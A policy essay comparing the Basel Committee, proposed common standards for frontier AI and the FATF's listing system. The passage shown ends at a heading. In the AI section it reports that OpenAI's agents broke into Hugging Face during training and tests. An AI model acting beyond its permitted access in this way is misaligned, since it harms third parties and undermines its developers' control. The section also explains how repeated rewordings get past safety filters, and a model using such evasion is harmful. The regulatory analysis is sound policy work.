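The financial crisis showed that banks could meet the Committee's standards and still be unsafe. Basel I generally required no capital against a bank's promise to lend for less than a year. Banks therefore moved mortgage securities into separate companies and backed those companies with short-term credit lines. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that banks had set up such companies with assets worth $1.3 trillion. When the securities lost value, the banks that had guaranteed them bore most of the losses.

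The British bank Northern Rock shows what could go wrong with Basel II. In June 2007, its supervisor approved the internal models it used to calculate its capital requirement. Its mortgages looked very safe, so the requirement fell sharply, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The direct cause of the run was the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from markets that had stopped lending, and the Committee had no minimum standard for that risk.

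The largest American commercial banks were still under the older rules when the crisis began, so Basel II was not to blame for all of it. But the Committee had spent years refining how banks measured the risk of each loan, and had given much less attention to whether they could survive a month without new funding.

Basel III dealt with many of these faults. It raised the minimum for common equity, the highest-quality capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. It also introduced liquidity standards. According to the Committee's own monitoring, the common equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% ten years later. Capital also rose relative to unweighted assets, so changes in how banks model risk do not explain the improvement. National politics and frightened investors would also have pushed banks to hold more capital, so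 the Committee deserves only part of the credit.

### Who shaped the rules, and who paid for them

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, blames Basel II's weaknesses on the large international banks, which had close contacts with the regulators and reached the negotiations before anyone else. By the time smaller banks and developing countries understood what was at stake, the Committee had already agreed to let banks use their own models, which benefited the banks big enough to build them. Lall expected the same to happen with Basel III.

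Young (2012) replied in *Transnational regulatory capture?* that access did not reliably bring influence. Banks lobbied the Committee constantly over Basel II, but it often turned them down. Both accounts could be true if the industry lost many arguments but won the few that mattered most. Basel III is harder for Lall to explain, because the Committee raised requirements despite the industry's objections. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, the big banks' main lobby, forecast that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. Regulators estimated a far smaller effect and went ahead, though the industry won long transition periods. The banks probably had the most influence when the public was paying little attention.

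Another criticism is that some governments used the Committee to move costs onto others. In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Oatley and Nabors trace the 1988 accord to American politics after the Latin American debt crisis. Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, but American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals that held less. An international rule allowed politicians to satisfy voters while imposing part of the cost on foreign banks. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it in New York and London, so they joined the negotiations.

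This explains the timing better than the idea that all the governments simply wanted safer banks, but it is less good at predicting who would lose from the accord. The two powers with the largest financial centres could force an agreement but could not fully control its effects. Japan secured the right to count part of the unrealised gains on its banks' shareholdings as capital, and Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that the accord did not remove Japanese banks' cost advantage. Their difficulties came later, when the Tokyo stock market fell and erased much of the gains they had counted as capital.

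### The last Basel III rules

Members agreed to apply the final Basel III rules, including the output floor, from 1 January 2023, but many are years late. In May 2024 the Basel Committee reported that about two-thirds of jurisdictions would have all or most of the rules in place that year, and that the rest planned to follow in 2025. But in March 2026, only about 75% had adopted the rules or would do so shortly, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

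Adoption also varies by rule. At the end of September 2025, the credit-risk rules and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions the Basel Committee (2025) counted, compared with nearly 40% for the new trading-risk rules. These figures slightly overstate adoption because the United States counts as one jurisdiction, while eight EU countries that share one set of rules are counted separately. A single EU decision therefore moves the total by 30 percentage points.

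| | Main rules | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed date | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| European Union | In force since January 2025, with temporary concessions | Postponed to January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | Not final | Not final |

American regulators published a proposal in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%. It was stricter than the Basel text in places, since it would have stopped banks from using their own models for credit risk. After fierce opposition from banks, a 2024 revision reduced the estimate to 9% for the largest banks. In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 version and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These set no date for banks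 to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that risk managers struggle to get money for a project without a deadline. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the rules would be final shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

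Delay in the United States led other regulators to delay too. The Bank of England put off its rules to January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation* reports that the EU postponed its trading rules for similar reasons. Each regulator feared that its banks would lose business to American rivals under lighter requirements. The Committee was supposed to control the temptation to hold back rules for this reason, but because it works by consensus, it had no way to do so once the largest market had stalled.

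The remaining rules would raise requirements only slightly on average. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, put the estimated increase for the world's most important banks at 1.8% of their requirement for Tier 1 (higher-quality) capital. But some banks could face much larger increases, and those banks have the most reason to lobby.

The standard has still had some success. Around four-fifths of members now apply rules on credit risk that no court could have made them adopt. The Committee can eventually get most members to follow a costly rule, but it cannot make them meet the deadline.

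### A standard that lost its biggest markets

The standard for banks' holdings of crypto-assets, which the Committee agreed in December 2022, has fared worse. It gives Bitcoin and similar assets a risk weight of 1,250%. Because banks must hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a bank with $100 of Bitcoin needs $100 of capital, compared with $8 for an ordinary company loan of the same size. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, get much lighter treatment if they meet strict conditions.

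Members were to apply the standard on banks' cryptoasset exposures from January 2025, but the date was later moved to January 2026. Skadden's *Bank Capital Standards for Cryptoasset Exposures Under the Basel Framework* (2024) said that Britain's regulator was committed to the standard in August 2024. PYMNTS's *US Seeks Review of Basel Committee Rules on Banks’ Crypto Holdings* reported that by 2025 none of Britain, the United States and the EU had committed to implementing the rules, and that the United States wanted them changed.

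Trade groups had also asked for a pause. FIA (2025), which represents the derivatives industry, argued in a letter that adoption had been slow and that the standard could not create a level playing field if only some countries applied it. In November 2025, six weeks before the rules were due, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of them. The Committee's stated reason was recent developments in the crypto market, though Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* mentions the trade groups' request alongside the decision. American opposition would probably have been enough to prompt the review without the lobbying, because a standard for dollar stablecoins has little effect if American banks do not follow it.

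The review was still going on when the Basel Committee (2026) met in May 2026. FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Committee promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but did not name the parts under review. Hong Kong applied the standard on schedule in January 2026, so its banks have spent almost a year under rules that the largest markets have not adopted and the Committee may soon rewrite. This gives Hong Kong's regulators a reason to wait before applying the next standard.

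## Writing common standards for frontier AI

The Basel Committee's rules spread without legal force because regulators could calculate a capital ratio, had powers over the banks that reported it, and could keep foreign banks out of their markets. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI, few governments have a supervisor who can order a developer to change course, and a developer can do dangerous work without selling anything abroad.

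### Why AI has no capital ratio

A capital ratio can compare a bank's protection with its risks because both are sums of money. For an AI model, the risk is roughly the harm it could do and the protection is the safeguards that prevent that harm, but the two have no common unit. If a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and its filters block 99% of harmful requests, no calculation from those two figures can show whether the safeguards are adequate.

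A standard-setter therefore has to combine cruder measures:

| Measure | Example of a rule | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Choosing which models to examine |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Stronger safeguards if a model completes half of a set of attack tasks | Deciding how much protection a model needs |
| Required safeguards | Filters must block 99% of harmful requests | Checking that protection before release |
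| Incident-reporting deadlines | A first report within 72 hours | Learning from failures |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, a fair estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes. A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the new model would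 fall below the threshold.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but scores depend on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time.

For a similar reason, safeguards are weaker than they appear. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies.

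A deadline for reporting safety incidents is much easier to agree on because it is unambiguous, but jurisdictions have still chosen different ones. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A common deadline would help regulators learn from failures, but it would not make models safer at release.

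### Supervisors and markets

Members of the Basel Committee could already give orders to banks when they began negotiating. In AI, the EU comes closest to having this kind of authority. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines.

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but no enforcement powers. It relies heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic declined to let the institute test its latest model before release, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Waiting makes Parliament less likely to legislate a test that other countries reject, but Britain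 will meanwhile be asking those countries to adopt standards that its own institute cannot enforce.

American evaluators also depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Access to foreign markets gives regulators some influence, because the big developers want customers everywhere. But developers can stay out of a market more easily than a bank can stay out of New York. In 2024, Meta kept some of its models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Market access also gives regulators no influence over a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and tests, when there was no product for a foreign regulator to refuse. Foreign regulators can therefore help enforce a standard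 for releases, but enforcing one for training depends almost entirely on the developer's home government.

### A sample standard

The following text is an illustration. No organisation has proposed it, and it deals only with cyberattacks.

1. This standard applies to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and to any other model that a national supervisor designates.
2. Before anyone outside the company uses the model, the developer shall have an independent evaluator test its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
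3. The evaluator shall use the tasks in the annex and make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability.
4. If the model completes at least half of the tasks, the developer shall install effective safeguards before release.
5. The developer shall report any serious incident to its supervisor within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.
6. The supervisor shall publish the test result, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
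7. Lines 3 and 4 lapse after twelve months unless members renew them.

Suppose two countries copy this into law word for word, and a developer brings the same model to both. The model's main training run took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and later fine-tuning took another 2 × 10²⁴. The model has a 30% chance of completing each task on any one attempt.

| Line | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
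| 1 | Counts all training: 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Counts the main run: 9 × 10²⁴ | B covers the model only if its supervisor designates it |
| 2 | Treats contractors as outsiders | Treats only customers as outsiders | A requires the test earlier |
| 3 | Allows ten attempts per task | Allows one | The model completes about 97% of tasks in A and 30% in B |
| 4 | Has experts attack the safeguards | Accepts a written description | Only A requires safeguards at all, because of line 3 |
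| 5 | Starts the clock at an engineer's first alert | Starts it when managers confirm the incident, ten days later | The report arrives up to three days after the alert in A, up to 13 in B |
| 6 | Publishes the score and the method | Publishes "met the standard" | Outsiders can compare only A's result with others |

Drafters could close most of these gaps by specifying the number of attempts or when the time limit starts, though no wording will fully define a "serious effort". Each added detail also gives members more to argue about and will become outdated sooner than the general duty.

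Reviewers who compared the two laws, as the Basel Committee's assessors do, would find both countries compliant. To find the difference, they would have to give both countries' evaluators the same model and compare the scores, much as the Committee once had 32 banks assess the same borrowers.

### The evaluation network

Governments already run exercises of this kind through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network planned to build common testing practices, possibly through joint exercises, and to develop shared ways of interpreting the results.

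In a pilot that autumn, American, British and Singaporean staff tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Another exercise tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or carried out cyberattacks. Members ran these exercises to improve their methods and did not pass or fail any model. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download, so no company had to grant access. A joint test of an unreleased frontier model would be much better preparation for setting a standard, but it would need the developer's agreement.

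In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) produced its first best-practice document in July, 20 months after the network's launch. It advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but says they may need to vary the prompts to get the best out of each model. This advice would be useful to any standard-setter, because if two institutes share a scoring method and still get different results, they can look for the cause in how they ran the model.

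The document covers only automated tests that already exist. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. A threshold for loss of control or weapons assistance would depend on the excluded tests. Members also left out how to interpret results, which they had promised to address in their mission statement. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next round of work will focus particularly on agents.

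The network has the right technical staff for a standard-setting body, but unlike Basel members, most of them cannot commit a regulator. The American centre intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions, according to NIST (2026), the agency that houses it. Basel members also advocate for their own countries' interests, so this does not disqualify the network. China's absence is a more serious problem. Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split AI standards.

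### ISO and IEC

Chinese and American experts already draft AI standards together at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both have national standards bodies as members, and many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and what they do when something goes wrong.

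Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but not whether a particular model can help someone attack a power grid.

The two organisations and the UN's telecommunications agency have also issued a Seoul Statement, in which they promise to take more account of human rights and of how people use AI in practice, according to techUK, a British trade association. The statement covers how to write standards and sets no limits for frontier models.

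ISO standards have a legal advantage because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. But a new ISO standard typically takes around three years, which is far too long for a set of hacking tasks. The ISO process is better suited to incident report formats and definitions. In 2024, CSIS found no consensus even on what counted as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system.

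### The Paris Declaration

President Macron tried a quicker route on 9 November 2026, when governments and companies signed a common text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three groups of commitments:

- **Evaluation:** The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
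- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warning:** The signatories will share information on serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries but ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

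The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The wording largely supports CeSIA's criticism. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now allows little outside testing could continue as before. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise requires nothing of them where an authority has not set or recognised any.

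The shutdown commitment is firmer and covers training and internal use, which rules about products usually miss. Outsiders will also be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies' models are in it. If it is still empty in a year, CeSIA's criticism will seem too mild.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take common standards to the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Koopman. Burnham compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. A few hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

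The government's own text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), appeared on 30 November. It names the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and proposes four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
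4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be embedded in the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This would go far beyond current practice if governments could require it.

The guardrails are principles, so two governments could differ even more in applying them than in applying the sample standard. The AI Security Institute is to provide the details and will publish material on new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the modest aim it set in October, which is to work with companies to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, not to mandate requirements.

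The G20 is the only political forum on this list that includes the United States, China and the EU. But on 2 September its members adopted the American-led *AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) and backed using existing regulators over creating new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain could work within this position by writing standards for existing regulators to apply. It would still have very little time to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

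The G20 also has no permanent secretariat, and Britain's presidency lasts only a year. Another body would have to maintain the standards afterwards, so the Compact should name a host. Britain has meanwhile started on a smaller scale with Canada. In October the two governments agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and to collaborate on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

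### An American body paid for by the companies

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would start with a standards body in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his July 2026 proposal for a body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. AI companies would fund the body, which he modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

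Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

The comparison with FINRA depends on that later step. FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. A company that disliked the verdict of a voluntary AI body could leave.

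The Council on Foreign Relations published advice on the design nine days after the proposal. Its contributors, who included former officials, thought a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but saw several problems. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, whereas FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets. They also expected officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry settle international standards.

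The last objection matters most for a common standard. If the United States made testing a condition of deployment, foreign developers would have to meet its rules to sell there, much as foreign banks had to take account of the Anglo-American capital standard in 1987. Other governments might accept the tests as a starting point if they could help revise them. They would have less reason to trust a result if American officials had classified the evidence for it.

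### Keeping up with the models

Frontier models can change substantially during even a 90-day consultation like the Basel Committee's. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, from late 2024 onwards, frontier models had needed only five months to double the length of the cyber tasks they could be relied on to finish, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the five-month doubling rate, task length would grow by about half over 90 days.

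A standard can keep up with frontier AI if it separates duties from tests. Members would agree on the duties by consensus and revise them rarely. A technical committee would update an annex listing the test tasks, and each new version would take effect after, say, 30 days unless several members objected. Because governments would have to accept tests before seeing them, the committee should have no power to add duties or widen the range of models covered. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after major changes to a model, because a result from March is weak evidence about a model altered in June.

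### Limiting companies' influence

Companies know most about their own models, so a standard written without their help would probably contain tests that do not work. But companies also have an interest in tests they can pass. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish safety policies had done so. The policies METR first compared, in 2024, all used capability thresholds. A standard-setter could start from these policies, but it should not simply adopt the limits companies chose for themselves.

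The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that only neutral funds pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. Separating the funding this way would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the standard-setter would still need experts who have worked for developers or hope to. It should therefore publish companies' comments, as the Basel Committee does, and let companies propose tests but not vote on them.

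Companies can also exert influence by controlling evidence. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect genuine secrets. A standard could require an evaluator to state how much a company removed and why, and let a supervisor read the full version.

### Standards that come too early

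A bad test can do more harm than no test, because a company whose model passes it can call the model safe. The science of testing is still developing. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its account of dangerous-capability testing as a snapshot of current practice. The AI Security Institute reported that members of the evaluation network agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not yet decided how to do so.

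It would be better for governments to standardise the settled parts first than to wait for the rest of the science. They could agree now on the format of incident reports, when the reporting period begins and what an evaluator must disclose about a test. Common test methods could follow, then pass marks. Waiting would leave each government with its own rules, and companies would build their procedures around them.

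Members could set a pass mark for a test only after two institutes, working separately on the same unreleased model, reach the same conclusion. If country A's evaluators find that the model completes 97% of the tasks and country B's find 30%, members should fix the method before they argue about the pass mark.

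## Enforcing through lists and markets: how the FATF works

The Basel Committee had no way to make the largest markets apply its crypto standard. The FATF cannot fine anyone either, but it has more influence over countries that neglect its rules on criminal money because others enforce those rules for it.

### Rating laws and results

The forty Recommendations cover most of what a government can do about criminal money. Among other things, they require governments to outlaw money laundering and terrorist financing, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, find out who really owns each company, and help foreign investigators.

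The FATF's peer reviews of states are called mutual evaluations. Under its published procedures (FATF, 2024), each evaluation has two parts. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the necessary laws and agencies, and rate it from compliant to non-compliant on each Recommendation. For effectiveness, they judge whether the system works, and rate it high, substantial, moderate or low on each of eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds of crime.

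The Basel Committee's reviews of its members' rules mostly lack the second part. A parliament can pass a law in weeks to please assessors, but a record of convictions takes several years to build.

The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and follows a six-year cycle, according to the FATF (2022). The FATF's plenary, the meeting of all members, takes place three times a year and normally discusses two or three evaluations each time. At six to nine evaluations a year, the FATF can just cover its 38 member countries and territories in one cycle, and evaluating the rest of the world this way would take decades.

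### How 38 members reach 200 jurisdictions

Nine regional bodies evaluate most other countries. Moneyval, which belongs to the Council of Europe, covers European countries outside the FATF and several small territories. It recently sent legal, financial and law-enforcement assessors to the Isle of Man. The Asia/Pacific Group evaluates countries from Australia to Mongolia. When a country belongs to both the FATF and a regional body, the two share the evaluation, as they did for Canada in 2026. Together, the FATF and the regional bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions.

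The regional bodies follow the FATF's methods closely. After the FATF changed its procedures in 2022, the group for eastern and southern Africa revised its own to match, according to ESAAMLG (2025).

Only the FATF's plenary can list a country, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explained. Uganda had no vote in the plenary during its four years on the grey list, which ended in February 2024. South Africa is the FATF's only African member.

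The FATF has begun to hear more from non-member countries. The FATF (2026) reports that Jamaica and Nigeria attended its June 2026 plenary as guests under their own flags, and that the chairs of the regional bodies now meet in a new consultative group. Neither change gives a non-member a say over its own listing.

### Monaco, from evaluation to removal

Monaco belongs to Moneyval but not to the FATF. Moneyval's assessors visited in early 2022, and its members adopted their report that December. The report found that Monaco needed to do much more to prosecute money laundering, confiscate criminal assets and supervise the businesses that handle money.

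A poor evaluation leads to a review by the FATF if it meets certain criteria. In the round that covered Monaco, any one of these was enough:

- a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations
- such a rating on at least three of six basic Recommendations, including those on terrorist financing and customer checks
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, with at least two of them low
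- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

A country could therefore have good ratings on 37 Recommendations and still enter the review.

Monaco then had a one-year observation period to fix the problems before the FATF decided whether to list it. Monaco set up a new authority to receive banks' reports of suspicious payments and supervise financial firms, and tightened its rules on sanctions. The FATF acknowledged these changes but put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024.

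When the FATF grey-lists a country, the government commits itself to an action plan with deadlines. Monaco's plan was mostly about results. Monaco had to punish businesses that broke the rules, hire staff for the new authority, speed up its courts, seize more property at home and ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets. In October 2025 Monaco was still one of 19 countries whose progress the FATF reviewed, according to Monaco Life's *FATF recognises Monaco's progress on anti-money laundering reforms but work remains*.

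In June 2026 the FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval but still had to inspect them on site (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). The FATF uses such visits to check that the reforms are working and that the government intends to keep them. It removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026, after 28 months on the list and nearly four years after Moneyval adopted its report.

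Monaco was an easy case in some respects because it is rich, its economy depends on foreign banks and wealthy foreigners, and its government wanted to cooperate. The FATF can show that Monaco's courts and supervisors became more active, but nobody has measured whether criminals now launder less money there.

### Sparing the poorest countries

Under the new round, each evaluated country receives a roadmap of the most important actions and has three years to complete them. At the end of that period, countries with minor problems report on their own progress, while others analyse the progress of countries with more serious problems. Only the weakest countries enter the review that can lead to a listing after a one-year observation period.

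The FATF (2024) also changed which of the weakest countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, a threshold raised from $5 billion. It leaves out the countries that the UN classes as least developed unless members agree that one poses a significant risk. A country included this way can have two years of observation instead of one.

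The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round. It makes sense to spare a country whose few banks handle little foreign money, because a listing could hurt its people far more than it would hurt criminals. But launderers may look for places that receive less attention, so members have to notice when a spared country starts to attract suspicious money.

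### The lists after October 2026

The most recent plenary left three countries on the black list and 18 on the grey list:

| List | Countries | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial links, for example by closing branches of North Korean banks |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Make extra checks on customers and payments |
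| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the FATF's findings into account when judging risk |

Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list at the same time, and no country joined it. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are among the world's least developed countries, but they entered the process under the old criteria.

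The FATF warned Vietnam, on its grey list since June 2023, that it would consider "next steps" unless the country made tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

Listing has not worked on Iran or North Korea. Iran has still not carried out most of its 2016 action plan. The FATF found that North Korea had increased its links to the international financial system, even though the FATF tells other countries to cut them. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, so a bad report from the FATF could add little to the pressure on them, and their leaders have other reasons to refuse to comply.

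### Who imposes the cost

Banks often do more than the FATF asks. The FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it tells members not to cut off whole classes of customer. Most of the cost of grey-listing comes from national law and banks' own caution.

National laws treat the lists differently:

| | Black list | Grey list |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Extra checks required | Extra checks required once the Commission adds the country to its own list |
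| Britain | Extra checks required | Not required because of the listing alone since 30 June 2026 |
| United States | Banks should consider the FATF's position; separate sanctions bar most business with Iran and North Korea | Banks should consider the FATF's position |

Extra checks, which regulators call enhanced due diligence, may involve asking where a customer's money came from, getting a senior manager's approval and watching the account more closely. EU law requires banks and other "gatekeepers" to carry out these checks, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. The Commission updates its list later than the FATF. The FATF added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands in June 2025, but the European Commission (2026) didn't publish the matching change until January 2026. Removals are also delayed, so a country can finish its reforms and still face the extra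 checks for months.

Britain once had no such delay. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *HMT Advisory Notice* told members that British regulations referred to both FATF lists "as they have effect from time to time", so a decision by the FATF's plenary in Paris changed British companies' legal duties at once, without a vote in Parliament. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that the duty to make extra checks now applies automatically only to black-listed countries. British banks must still make these checks where they find a high risk, but the grey list has lost much of its legal force in one of the world's main financial centres.

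The American regulator takes a looser approach. On the day of the October changes, it told banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank might take such advice very seriously because the penalties for missing actual money laundering are severe. TD Bank, for example, agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion in 2024.

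Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad and spends $20,000 a year on compliance checks (these figures are invented). After the FATF lists the small bank's country, the checks cost $60,000. The New York bank now loses $10,000 a year on the account and might close it, although it has seen nothing suspicious. If the account earned $500,000 a year, the bank would keep it.

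Fear of a fine makes small accounts even less attractive. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, twice what the small account earns. A listing can therefore do the most harm to banks that handle little money, while large ones keep their connections.

International lenders add to the pressure. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the FATF's Recommendations when they review countries' financial systems. The IMF's 2019 loan programme for Pakistan included progress on the country's action plan.

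Some of the pressure then comes from inside the listed country. Foreign banks ask its companies more questions or turn them away, which gives the companies a reason to lobby their government to do better, "or at least to improve its standing with the FATF", in the words of the Institute for Financial Integrity. A government may improve its standing by learning how to satisfy assessors, without catching many more criminals.

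### Whether listing changes laws

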